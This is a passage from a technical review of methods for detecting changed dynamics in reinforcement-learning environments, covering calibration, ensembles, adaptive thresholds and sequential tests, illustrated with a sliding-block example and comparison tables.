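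They tested the detector in four simulated environments, including Pendulum, in which a motor has to swing a rod upright. For each environment they ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the actions, and 500 with physical parameters set to random values in these ranges:

| Environment | Parameter, training value and range |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | Gravity −10 (−0.1 to −12); wind power 0.3 (0 to 40); turbulence 0.3 (0 to 40) |
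| Ant | Torque scaling 1 (0.5 to 1.5) |
| Pendulum | Gravity 10 (0.1 to 50); mass 1 (0.1 to 10); length 1 (0.1 to 5); maximum velocity 8 (1 to 20) |
| CartPole | Gravity 10 (0.1 to 50); cart mass 1 (0.1 to 10); pole length 0.5 (0.1 to 5); pole mass 0.1 (0.01 to 1) |

The ranges include fivefold gravity and tenfold mass, but also values close to the training value, so some altered episodes may barely differ from clean ones. Prashant and colleagues compared their detector with PEDM and with DEXTER, the window-based detector that Nasvytis and colleagues developed. The AUROC values were:

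| Environment | Parameters: autoencoders | Parameters: PEDM | Parameters: DEXTER | Actions: autoencoders | Actions: PEDM | Actions: DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Ant | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Pendulum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| CartPole | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The autoencoders clearly beat PEDM on changed parameters in LunarLander and CartPole, but the two performed about equally in Ant and Pendulum. DEXTER was better at detecting disturbed actions in every environment except LunarLander. Prashant and colleagues report that their detector outperforms the others by at least 17 per cent in LunarLander and 8 per cent in CartPole when both kinds of change are combined. Those margins hold against PEDM, but their own figures give margins of only 16 and 6 per cent over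 DEXTER.

The detector also distinguished rarely visited, highly uncertain states from familiar ones in the unaltered environments, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.94. Prashant and colleagues count this as a success, but it would cause false alarms in a detector of dynamics shifts.

These results don't show whether the guarantee holds, because AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, and Prashant and colleagues do not report how many anomalies or clean transitions the detector flagged at any particular δ.

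### What the detection rule does at δ = 0.05

Suppose the rule is applied to one network with 1,000 clean errors in its calibration list, and δ is 0.05, so the claimed detection rate is 95 per cent. The threshold is the 50th smallest error, which is the 5th percentile of the clean errors. A new clean error is equally likely to have any of 1,001 ranks, and 951 of them put it at or above the threshold, so the detector flags 95 per cent of clean transitions.

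With five networks, the detector flags between 75 and 95 per cent of clean transitions, depending on how closely the networks' errors agree. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also produces a high false-alarm rate, and they use the ensemble to reduce false alarms. But requiring all five errors to reach the threshold also makes the detector less likely to flag altered transitions.

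With δ = 0.95, the threshold would be the 95th percentile of the clean errors. The rule would then be a reasonable detector, with a false-alarm rate of at most about 5 per cent per step, but its guaranteed detection rate would also be 5 per cent.

Even these detection rates depend on an assumption about the altered environment. With one network, the assumption is that altered transitions reach the threshold at least as often as clean ones do. This is plausible for most changes, but it can fail when a change makes the environment more predictable. For example, a change might reduce the noise in the block's motion from 0.02 to 0.001. If the score is the squared prediction error of a perfect model, the 5th percentile of the clean scores corresponds to an error of 0.00125. Only 21 per cent of altered steps would reach that threshold and be detected, instead of the claimed 95 per cent.

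Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak, because an alarm that went off at random on 95 per cent of steps, regardless of the environment, would have the same guaranteed detection rate. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* explains that calibration cannot guarantee detection without failure data or assumptions about the altered conditions. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the data change drastically but the conformal p-values stay uniformly distributed, so no test that uses only those p-values can detect the change.

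A useful guarantee requires examples of the changes the detector should catch. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrate a warning system on unsafe situations and bound the share it misses. Keeping that share below ε requires only about 1/ε examples. For the block, an engineer could record 19 altered runs and take the highest score after the change in each. If the alarm sounds at or above the smallest of these 19 scores, the detector misses 1 in 20 new altered runs on average.

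The clean episodes give the lowest acceptable threshold, and the altered runs give the highest. If the lowest is below the highest, any threshold between them meets both the false-alarm and detection requirements. Otherwise the score isn't good enough to meet both, and the engineer has to accept more false alarms, more misses or a longer delay.

The detection guarantee covers only changes like those in the altered runs. Nineteen runs with doubled friction provide no guarantee for a weak motor or for a friction coefficient of 0.6. Luo and colleagues assume that the unsafe examples are exchangeable with each unsafe situation the system will encounter. This assumption is reasonable for a known type of fault that recurs, but much harder to defend for changes nobody anticipated.

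### Thresholds that adapt to the shift

A fixed threshold can produce too many alarms after harmless changes, such as a motor warming up, so engineers may want it to adapt. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, provide a method for prediction intervals when the data keep changing. After each outcome, they update the nominal error rate αₜ that determines the width of the next interval:

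αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ controls how fast αₜ adapts. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next interval. Gibbs and Candès prove that over T steps the share of misses differs from α by at most about 1/(γT), for any sequence of data. In tests on stock prices, their intervals continued to cover about 90 per cent of outcomes in periods when a version with a fixed αₜ did not, including the 2008 financial crisis.

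That is what a forecaster needs, but a dynamics-shift detector raises an alarm at every miss, so the theorem implies that its alarm rate returns to α even if the friction never returns to normal.

In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) calculates how many extra alarms a shift can produce before the threshold adapts to it. The detector raises its threshold by η(1 − α) after an alarm and lowers it by ηα after a quiet step, so each alarm beyond the expected number leaves the threshold higher by η. If the scores rise permanently by h, the threshold eventually rises by h too, after about h/η extra alarms in total. In simulations with η = 0.05, a rise of one standard deviation produced exactly 20 extra alarms in every run, and a rise of three produced 60.

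For the block, let the score be how far the velocity falls below the prediction, in standard deviations. If friction doubles at v = 1 and the force stays at 1, the average score rises by 2.5. With η = 0.05, this produces about 50 extra alarms before the alarm rate returns to its previous level. An operator would probably notice such a burst. But if the score takes 5,000 steps to rise by the same amount, the 50 extra alarms are spread over the whole period, and with α at 10 per cent, the alarm rate would be 11 per cent during the change.

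*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports an example from outside robotics, in which a language model answers multiple-choice questions and the method returns a set of plausible answers. After a harmful change in the questions, the share of sets that missed the right answer rose from 12.6 to 48.6 per cent with a fixed threshold, but only from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent with an adaptive one. The adaptive threshold kept the error rate low, as intended, so the error rate gave almost no sign of the change.

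Adding recent scores to the calibration set causes the same problem. Suppose the set always contains the block's latest 1,000 scores and the target alarm rate is 1 per cent. Just after friction doubles, 57 per cent of steps trigger an alarm. The rate falls to about 10 per cent once the set contains 100 scores from after the change, and returns to 1 per cent once it contains 1,000. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) both address this problem by comparing every new score with a fixed set of scores from before any change.

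Slow changes can go undetected even with a fixed reference. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added gradual drift to the velocity readings of four simulated robots and compared a forward model's errors with a baseline from before the drift. The detection rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero when the drift was slow enough. Because the baseline was fixed, adaptation cannot explain this result, although Atarmla cites it as an example of adaptive detectors learning to treat a fault as normal.

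If harmless changes make an adaptive threshold necessary, an operator can monitor the threshold. In Atarmla's detector, the threshold's net movement equals η times the number of extra alarms, so it settles about 2.5 standard deviations higher after the friction doubles. A second alarm that sounds when the threshold passes a fixed limit would catch both the slow change and the sudden one.

That limit has to allow for how far harmless changes can go. Suppose warming and cooling can move the block's average error by up to 0.0001 per step in either direction, with no limit on the total, and the detector must keep its false-alarm rate at 5 per cent throughout. If a fault raises the error by 0.0002 per step while cooling lowers it by 0.0001, the net rise of 0.0001 produces the same readings as harmless warming. No detector can flag this fault more than 5 per cent of the time, however large it becomes.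 If the engineer knows that temperature never moves the average error by more than 0.01 in total, a fault that eventually shifts it by 0.05 can no longer produce the same readings as a harmless change.

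## Telling a changed environment from a rarely visited region

Calibration limits false alarms only in conditions like those of the clean runs. Suppose the block never went faster than 3 in any clean run. An operator then starts it at a velocity of 5, and it slows down more than the forward model predicts. Friction above a velocity of 3 may have doubled last week, or it may always have been that high, perhaps because of air resistance. Each clean run and each reading since is as probable under one explanation as under the other. The detector has only these data, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. The alarm is correct if friction changed and false if it didn't, so at these velocities the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate.

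More data from the new region does not help the agent tell whether the dynamics there have changed. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) raises the question of how many times an agent must observe an unlikely trajectory before concluding that the dynamics have changed. Near v = 1, where clean data are plentiful, three transitions after friction doubles are typically over a thousand times more probable under doubled friction than under the original. At v = 5 no number of transitions is enough, because even with ten thousand the agent could measure the current friction precisely but could not learn what it was before.

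Deciding whether the dynamics have changed at v = 5 therefore requires evidence from velocities with more data. If an engineer knows that friction is proportional to velocity, 100 clean transitions near v = 1 give the coefficient with a standard error of 0.02, and the prediction at v = 5 with a standard error of 0.01. An error of 0.25 would then show that the dynamics had changed. But this conclusion depends on the assumed proportionality, which rules out extra air resistance in advance. A neural network has no such formula, and its predictions at v = 5 depend on its design and its random starting weights. Prashant and colleagues clearly define state-based and environment-based execution, but the data cannot always show which of the two has occurred.

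### Combining error with disagreement

If an ensemble's members disagree mainly where clean data are lacking, as *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes, their disagreement can help explain a large prediction error:

| | Low disagreement | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | Probably no change, or a change that has no effect in this state | Sparse coverage, where the ensemble's average prediction happened to be right |
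| High error | Changed dynamics, a faulty sensor, chance, or a mistake that all members share | Sparse coverage, changed dynamics, or both |

The strongest evidence of a dynamics shift is high error with low disagreement, especially if the error lasts. High error with high disagreement is ambiguous, because a shift often carries the agent into unfamiliar states. Low error with high disagreement doesn't justify an alarm, but it shows where more clean data would be useful.

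Low disagreement between ensemble members is meaningful only if they do not share the same mistake. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) uses low disagreement to identify the states where a planner can rely on a learned model, but assumes that each network has enough capacity to represent the true dynamics. According to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks used in place of engineering simulations, engineers have to test whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

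High disagreement can also occur in states the agent knows fairly well. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) added a trap state to a simple chain. In that state, the agent stayed put or moved on with equal probability, whatever it did. The models disagreed there because they had trained on different outcomes for the same input. The block's noisier state would have the same effect. If 25 clean transitions start there, the average outcome has a standard error of 0.02, compared with 0.004 in the quiet state, and ensemble members trained on different bootstrap samples will differ by about the standard error. More visits reduce both figures.

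### Dividing the error by the total spread

A detector can divide each error by the ensemble's total predictive standard deviation, which includes noise and disagreement, instead of sorting steps into four categories. Suppose the block moves at v = 5 with a force of 2.5, which should hold its velocity steady. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.10, the total is √(0.02² + 0.10²), or 0.102.

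| Event at v = 5 | Error | Error divided by noise alone | Error divided by total spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, but the ensemble's mean is off by 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.49 |
| Friction doubled, and the ensemble's mean was right for the old friction | 0.25 | 12.5 | 2.45 |

Dividing the error by the total spread makes the harmless miss look ordinary, but also removes most of the evidence of the change. At a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations, which gives a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per step for Gaussian errors, doubled friction would trigger an alarm on only 26 per cent of steps. At the threshold of about 4 standard deviations that a 200-step episode requires, it would almost never trigger one. Doubled friction causes an error five times as large at v = 5 as at v = 1, but the score is slightly lower at v = 5 because the ensemble is much more uncertain there.

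Waiting longer does not restore the lost sensitivity. Noise averages out over repeated steps, but a network's error at v = 5 is the same every time the block returns there. Suppose the ensemble's mean is off by 0.10, an ordinary error given its spread. Each step then has a score of 0.98. A detector that averages 100 such steps and treats them as independent computes a deviation of 9.8 standard deviations and raises a false alarm. The correct standard deviation for the average is √(0.10² + 0.02²/100), which is still 0.10, so doubled friction stays within 2.5 standard deviations however many steps the detector averages.

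A persistent bias in a model's predictions is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't by itself show that the environment has changed, because a model is usually also biased in regions it never trained on. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2024) describes a detector that looks for bias in a transition model's behavior when the dynamics change subtly. The paper reports a low false-positive rate in preliminary tests in the CARLA driving simulator, but its abstract gives no figures.

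The evidence that dividing by predicted spread helps is modest. When Beddow and colleagues tested their crane detector using prediction error alone, dividing it by the network's predicted standard deviation raised average precision from 0.88 to 0.90 with precise measurements and from 0.55 to 0.59 with camera data. That standard deviation came from a single network and did not include ensemble disagreement, so the experiment supports adjusting for noise but provides little evidence about rarely visited states.

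### When the spread is too small

Dividing by the total spread works only if the spread is about as large as the model's actual errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested this on a published model that predicts the joint and body readings of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The model has five output networks, and a policy trained inside it receives less reward when the networks disagree more. Singh compared this disagreement with the model's errors on recorded walking data.

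Even for predictions one step ahead, only 16 per cent of errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble's spread, compared with 68 per cent for a calibrated Gaussian. The spread would have to be 6.6 times as large to reach 68 per cent. For predictions 100 steps ahead, the share fell to 4.6 per cent. Some shortfall is expected, because disagreement between ensemble members leaves out noise and any mistake they all share. The model's separate noise estimate was too small to make up the difference, since it was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. Singh attributes this small estimate to the training loss, which is the squared error of a value drawn from the predicted distribution. On average this equals (μ − y)² + σ², where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and y is the outcome. Shrinking σ therefore always reduces the loss, and the best value is zero.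 The Gaussian negative log-likelihood avoids this problem.

Each of the five networks also shares 89 per cent of its parameters with the others, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on. Singh trained new ensembles to measure the effect. With a shared trunk, the mean squared one-step error was 7.6 times what the spread implied, compared with 2.6 times for five fully separate networks. Both figures come from only four stretches of walking. The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so their size may explain part of the improvement.

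Such a shortfall would cause false alarms for the block. If the true uncertainty at v = 5 is 0.10 but the members' spread is 6.6 times too small, the detector will use a total standard deviation of 0.025. An ordinary prediction error of 0.10 in an unchanged environment will then score 4.0.

Disagreement was much better at ranking errors than at estimating their size. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Multiplying the spread by a correction factor for each prediction length brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to the expected 68 per cent, but at 100 steps only 84 per cent were within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95 per cent. Large errors, the ones that cross an alarm threshold, were still too common. Singh's data cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the results do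 not separate rare states from common ones. An ensemble can therefore be overconfident even on ordinary walking data, but the results do not measure how much worse the overconfidence gets farther from that data.

World models can also become overconfident when they predict many steps ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-type world models on four simulated control tasks and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. They let the models predict 50 steps ahead without new images, starting from familiar and unfamiliar states. From unfamiliar states, the ensemble's disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predictions had drifted back to well-known parts of the latent space, where the networks agreed. When the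 models received new images and predicted only one step at a time, errors from unfamiliar starting states shrank.

A detector should therefore measure the ensemble's disagreement one step ahead, starting from a latent state that includes the latest image. Berger and colleagues describe one-step disagreement as informative, but they chose their unfamiliar starting states for high disagreement, so their experiment could not reveal unfamiliar states that had low disagreement.

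*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that ensembles have given good coverage outside their training data in some examples, although they rarely match Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from that data. In the paper's own experiments, ensembles with more than ten members gave no appreciable improvement.

### Suppressing alarms where data are sparse

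A density gate ignores large errors in states and actions that are rare in the clean data. Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, built one for robot arms that learn tasks from human demonstrations. For each skill, a probability model learns which velocities and forces go with each position of the robot's hand. During a task, the monitor makes two checks:

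1. It calculates how common the current hand position was in the demonstrations. If the density is below the lowest value in the training data, the monitor is not confident.
2. If it is confident, it measures how far the velocity and force are from their expected values, allowing for how much they normally vary. A distance greater than any in the training data counts as an anomaly.

Either result has to persist for a set number of cycles before the robot reacts. A confirmed anomaly stops the robot. If the monitor is not confident, the robot continues under human supervision and the new data refine the model. In one test, the robot dropped an object it was carrying, and the monitor confirmed the anomaly after 300 milliseconds. In another, the monitor detected all four faults the researchers staged while a gripper pressed against a box, including jammed slides and a person pulling on the gripper.

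A gate can also use disagreement. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a predicted next state only if the variance between ensemble members is below the 99th percentile of the variance on its training data. Fewer than 5 per cent of the actions it evaluated failed this check. Because the check depends only on how disagreement ranks the states, scaling all the variances by the same factor would not change which predictions pass. This suits the ensembles in Singh's tests, which ranked errors well but underestimated their size.

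A gate that only discards alarms fails when the shift takes the agent out of the familiar region. Under the policy u = 1.5 − v, doubled friction pushes the block's velocity out of its usual range of 0.89 to 1.11 after about three steps, and the velocity settles near 0.75. With the threshold of 0.081 for 200-step episodes, the detector has about a one-in-seven chance of catching the change during those three steps. After that, the gate suppresses nearly every alarm, even though friction is still doubled, at 1.0. Without the gate, a detector whose model predicted the old dynamics correctly at 0.75 would raise an alarm after about 55 steps on average.

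The problem is likely to be common. Mittag and colleagues note that scaling the state changes in their simulators took agents into states the agents had never encountered in training. In their main comparison, ensemble disagreement alone separated altered from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.864. A gate that discarded the steps with the most disagreement would therefore discard altered steps more often than clean ones. However, three of the four alterations in that comparison corrupted the observations, so the figure could differ for changes in physics.

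Willibald and Lee's monitor avoids silent suppression because low density triggers human supervision. But their robot also learns from the supervisor's corrections. In one case it pressed too weakly to compress a pair of springs, a person added force, and the updated model used more force from then on. If a worn motor had caused the weak push, the same procedure would have taught the robot to treat the wear as normal, unless the supervisor noticed the cause.

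How long the agent stays in an unfamiliar region is also informative. If someone pushes the block down to 0.75 and friction is unchanged, the policy brings it back above 0.89 in about six steps. If friction has doubled, the block stays near 0.75. A detector can therefore ignore short excursions and raise a separate alarm for long ones. The alarm would mean that the agent is somewhere the frozen policy does not normally take it, whether because of changed dynamics, a faulty sensor or some lasting outside influence. It is uncertain whether this alarm would improve on a good prediction score, since adding a measure of state and action occupancy did not improve Mittag and colleagues' detector.

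*TRIAGE* (2026) also keeps the two kinds of evidence separate. It treats unusual observations as a sign of a degraded sensor and large prediction errors as a sign of changed dynamics, and it responds to each differently. In its experiments the two signals were nearly independent. They are less likely to be independent after a lasting shift, because the shift can raise the prediction error and then take the agent to states where correct observations look unusual.

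### Comparing two classifiers

A detector with a batch of deployment data can distinguish a change in the dynamics from a change in which states the agent visits. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) does this with two classifiers that estimate the probability that an example comes from the deployment data rather than the clean data. One classifier receives the state, action and next state, and the other receives only the state and action.

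By Bayes' rule, the log-odds from the classifier that receives all three are

ln [p(new | s, a, s′) / p(clean | s, a, s′)] = ln [P_new(s′ | s, a) / P_clean(s′ | s, a)] + ln [p_new(s, a) / p_clean(s, a)] + ln [p(new) / p(clean)].

The terms on the right measure how much the dynamics differ, how much more often the agent visits this state and action in the new data, and how large the two datasets are. For the classifier that receives only the state and action, the log-odds are

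ln [p(new | s, a) / p(clean | s, a)] = ln [p_new(s, a) / p_clean(s, a)] + ln [p(new) / p(clean)].

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves ln [P_new(s′ | s, a) / P_clean(s′ | s, a)], which depends only on the dynamics. Suppose the two datasets are the same size and the classifiers are perfect:

| Transition | Log-odds from s, a and s′ | Log-odds from s and a | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
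| Friction doubled, and the agent now visits this state a tenth as often | 0.82 | −2.30 | 3.125 |
| Nothing changed, but the agent now visits this state 100 times as often | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 |

The first row is the earlier step from v = 1 with a force of 1 and a reading of 1.00. Its difference of 3.125 nats equals the extra negative log-likelihood already calculated. A detector that used only the classifier with the next state would give the unchanged transition the higher score.

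Eysenbach and colleagues developed the method to train policies rather than to flag changes. It reduces the reward for transitions that are likely in a simulator but unlikely in the real environment. In a test on a simulated robot arm with a broken joint, removing the state-action classifier made the policy considerably worse. Without that classifier, a transition can look typical of one environment just because the agent visits that state more often there. Both classifiers also need the action as an input. In a small grid world where "up" and "down" had swapped effects in one square, a random policy produced the same mix of next states as before the swap. An earlier method that ignored the action failed in every trial, while the two-classifier method succeeded in 80 per cent.

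This method needs a batch of new transitions, so the detector can't use it on the first surprising step. Classifiers also overfit small batches. Eysenbach and colleagues added random noise to the inputs to prevent this, and the policy did poorly with either too little noise or too much. A detector should fit the classifiers on some episodes and apply them to others. Repeating the procedure with a second clean batch in place of the new data then shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

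The method also requires overlap between the two datasets. If no clean transition started near v = 5, perfect classifiers would both give a transition from there a probability of 1 of being new. Both log-odds would then be infinite and their difference undefined. A neural network would still output a number, but that number would depend on how the network extrapolates.

### Returning to familiar states and refitting the model

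If the agent can return to a state and action for which it has plenty of clean data, it can test the dynamics there. Under the policy u = 1.5 − v, the usual force at v = 1 is 0.5, which should hold the velocity at 1.00. With doubled friction, the velocity falls to 0.95. The average of ten tests has a standard deviation of 0.0063, so a drop of 0.05 would stand out. The frozen policy would not return the block to v = 1 after the change, so another controller would have to push it there before each test.

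Failing this test is strong evidence that something has changed, because sparse coverage can't explain an error in a familiar state. Passing it rules out only changes that affect that state. If friction had doubled only above a velocity of 3, the block would pass every test at v = 1. The tests should therefore use familiar states where the suspected change would have an effect. Some machines return to a familiar state without extra effort because every episode starts from the same position. For others, such as a car that has begun to slide, it may be too dangerous to go back to the earlier speed.

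When returning is impossible, an engineer can refit the model on the new data and check whether it still predicts the old data. Suppose the engineer knows the form of the block's equation. After friction doubles, 100 transitions near v = 0.75 give a coefficient of about 1.0 with a standard error of 0.027. The refitted model then predicts values about 0.05 too low for the clean transitions at v = 1, so no single coefficient fits both datasets. If nothing has changed, the new data give a coefficient near 0.5, and the refitted model still predicts the old data well.

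The result is much less reliable with a neural network. If the network trains only on the new data, it may predict the old data badly just because training overwrote what it had learned. If it trains on both datasets and they don't overlap, it can learn a friction of 1.0 near v = 0.75 and 0.5 near v = 1. It then predicts both datasets well, so the change looks like sparse coverage.

A better test is to train two networks on the combined data and give one an extra input that labels each transition as old or new. If the label improves predictions on held-out episodes, the two datasets have different dynamics in at least some of the states they share. Where the datasets don't overlap, the label can be inferred from the state, so it adds no information.

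### Measuring false alarms in rare states

An overall false-alarm rate can hide how badly a detector performs in rare states. If 1 per cent of clean steps start in such states, a detector that raises alarms on half of them and on 0.5 per cent of the others still has an overall rate of about 1 per cent. Prashant and colleagues' tests and Zollicoffer and colleagues' grid world with a door suggest that sparse coverage raises scores, but neither study reports a separate false-alarm rate for rarely visited states.

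An engineer can measure the false alarm rate in a rarely visited region by leaving out part of the clean data. For the block, this would mean collecting clean runs at many velocities, removing every transition above v = 3, and fitting and calibrating the detector on the rest. Every alarm on the removed transitions is false because they come from the unchanged environment. Altered runs above v = 3 then give the detection rate in the same region. Comparing both rates with and without a density gate or a discount for disagreement shows how many false alarms each method prevents and how many real changes it misses. The test should cover several regions, because an ensemble whose members disagree above v = 3 may still agree on a wrong prediction below v = 0.5.

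## How large a change in friction, mass or actuators can be detected

Noise can hide a small change even at velocities where clean data are plentiful. The time a detector needs to find the change depends on how far the change moves the next state relative to the size of the noise.

### Evidence per step

Suppose a perfect forward model predicts the next velocity with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ. A change then moves the true mean to μ₁ = μ₀ + δ and leaves the noise as it was. The evidence that a reading x gives for the new dynamics over the old is the logarithm of the ratio of their probability densities:

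ln [p₁(x) / p₀(x)] = [(x − μ₀)² − (x − μ₁)²] / (2σ²).

After the change, x equals μ₀ + δ + ε, where ε is the noise. Substituting this gives (δ² + 2δε) / (2σ²). Since the noise averages zero, each step supplies on average

δ² / (2σ²) nats of evidence.

The evidence adds up over steps. At 6.9 nats, the readings are 1,000 times as probable under the new dynamics as under the old. For the block at v = 1 and u = 1, three changes give these figures:

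| Change | Shift in the mean | Shift in standard deviations | Nats per step | Steps to reach 6.9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass up 20 per cent | 0.0083 | 0.42 | 0.087 | 80 |
| Motor 20 per cent weaker | 0.020 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Friction doubled | 0.050 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 3 |

These are averages, and single runs vary widely. When the expected total is 6.9 nats, its standard deviation is 3.7, whichever change has occurred.

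The average evidence per step, D, also limits how quickly any detector can respond. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) shows that the delay of a cumulative-sum test, which adds up these log ratios, approaches ln γ / D as the average number of steps between false alarms, γ, grows. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to language models, explains that no detector that uses only past and present observations can have a shorter delay. Going from one false alarm per thousand steps to one per million therefore only doubles the delay, but halving the size of the change quadruples it.

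Adding up evidence over several steps detects a change much faster than waiting for one large error. For 200-step episodes with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per episode, a threshold on single errors took about 17 steps to detect doubled friction. A cumulative-sum test with the same false-alarm rate needs three or four steps.

A test on signed errors has to be designed for a specific change. A detector that adds up squared errors doesn't, but it ignores their sign, which carries most of the evidence when the shift is small. To separate the heavier block from the normal one equally well, the squared-error detector would need roughly 900 steps, compared with 80 for the signed test. The gap is smaller for the weaker motor, at 28 steps compared with 14. A compromise is to run several signed tests at once, one for each likely change.

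### When a change leaves no trace

Friction acts on the block through its velocity, so a change in friction cannot be detected when the velocity is zero. Likewise, a change in motor strength cannot be detected when the commanded force is zero, nor a change in mass when the acceleration is zero. The values in the last column below hold if the frozen policy u = 1.5 − v stays in control.

| Change | Size of the shift | Invisible when | Steps to reach 6.9 nats |
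|---|---|---|---|
| Mass up 20 per cent | 0.017 × net force | Speed is constant | 5,200 |
| Motor 20 per cent weaker | 0.02 × commanded force | Commanded force is zero | 43 |
| Friction doubled | 0.05 × velocity | Block is at rest | 3 |

The policy holds the velocity near 1, where force and friction balance and mass has no effect. The heavier block is detectable only because noise keeps disturbing the speed. A constant force of 1 helps little, because the block stops accelerating when it reaches a velocity of 2, and the whole acceleration from v = 1 supplies about 1.1 nats of evidence. Achieving the 80 steps in the earlier table therefore requires repeatedly returning the block to v = 1 and pushing it with a force of 1.

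*Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) tested one simulated fault under 196 constant inputs. The detector found the fault in a single step under some inputs but needed at least 42 steps under others.

A change may also affect only some actions. One test in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues alters the dynamics only when the agent takes one particular action. If a policy takes that action on a tenth of its steps, evidence accumulates a tenth as fast as it would if the change affected every step.

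In the extreme case, the current policy never uses the faulty part. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a fault dormant, meaning that the observed trajectories have exactly the same distribution with and without it. Each step then provides no evidence of the fault, so neither a better model nor a longer wait can help detect it. For example, a robot might have a weak joint that it doesn't use in its current task but will need for the next one.

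Visiting different states also helps to identify a fault. *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (2025) studies faults in the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. One fault adds the same friction at every speed, and another adds friction in proportion to speed. The two can look identical if the wheel is observed at only one speed, but observing it at a second speed distinguishes them.

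### How feedback hides a fault

A controller that corrects its own errors can hide a fault from any detector that uses only the state. Suppose the block's controller raises the force whenever the velocity is below 1. When friction doubles, the velocity drops briefly, the force climbs from 0.5 to 1.0, and the velocity returns to 1. A forward model that receives only the velocity then predicts 1.00, which matches the observed velocity. A model that also receives the force predicts 1.05, so it is wrong by 2.5 standard deviations on every step.

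If the model receives the action, this correction makes the friction change easier to detect. Under the weaker policy u = 1.5 − v, the velocity settles at 0.75 after friction doubles, and each step provides 1.76 nats of evidence. The controller that restores the velocity to 1 raises this to 3.125 nats.

*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback generally weakens a fault's effect and makes detection harder. In its tests on a laboratory helicopter under feedback control, the detectors still found all three faults. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that rising torque with little movement may mean that a joint has jammed. Neither the torque nor the movement needs to look unusual on its own. Feedback may also be one reason why Danesh and Fern's detector, which receives no actions, was worse at detecting changed dynamics than sensor faults.

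The model should take the policy's commanded action as input. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes a failing actuator as a mismatch between the commanded action and the one the robot executes. Suppose the block's motor delivers 0.8 when the policy commands 1. A model that receives the delivered force correctly predicts 1.03, so the fault doesn't affect the score. If the model receives the command instead, it predicts 1.05, and the fault appears as an error of 0.02.

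Where a sensor measures the delivered force, the detector can run two models, one that takes the motor command as input and one that takes the measured force. An error in only the command model suggests a change in the motor, while errors in both suggest a change in something else, such as friction or mass.

### Model error and the smallest detectable change

With a perfect model and enough time, a detector could find any change that affects the states it observes. For example, if friction rises from 0.5 to 0.51, each step at v = 1 provides 0.00125 nats of evidence, so about 5,500 steps would be enough. A learned model has prediction errors, which make the smallest detectable change larger.

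If the model's errors vary from step to step like noise, they slow detection but don't prevent it. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.03, on top of the block's noise of 0.02. The total variance is then 3.25 times that of the block's noise alone, so the times to detect the changes in mass, motor and friction rise from 80, 14 and 3 steps to about 260, 45 and 8.

A constant error is worse, because averaging over more steps doesn't remove it. If the model could be wrong by 0.01 at v = 1 and u = 1, the detector can't attribute a shift of that size to the environment. A 10 per cent loss of motor strength, a 25 per cent increase in mass and a rise in friction from 0.5 to 0.6 each cause a shift of 0.01. The 20 per cent increase in mass causes a smaller shift, so the detector can't attribute it to the environment either, however many steps it observes.

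Clean data can reveal a constant error in a particular state, but only as precisely as the amount of data allows. If the detector compares N new transitions with n clean ones from the same state and action, the expected evidence is

δ² / [2σ² (1/n + 1/N)] nats.

As N grows, this approaches nδ² / (2σ²), so the number of clean transitions limits the total, however many new transitions the detector observes. Reaching 6.9 nats for the heavier block requires more than 80 clean transitions near that state and action. With 160 clean transitions, the detector needs about 160 new ones. An engineer who knows the form of the equation can pool data from other states and needs fewer.

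### Experiments with changes of known size

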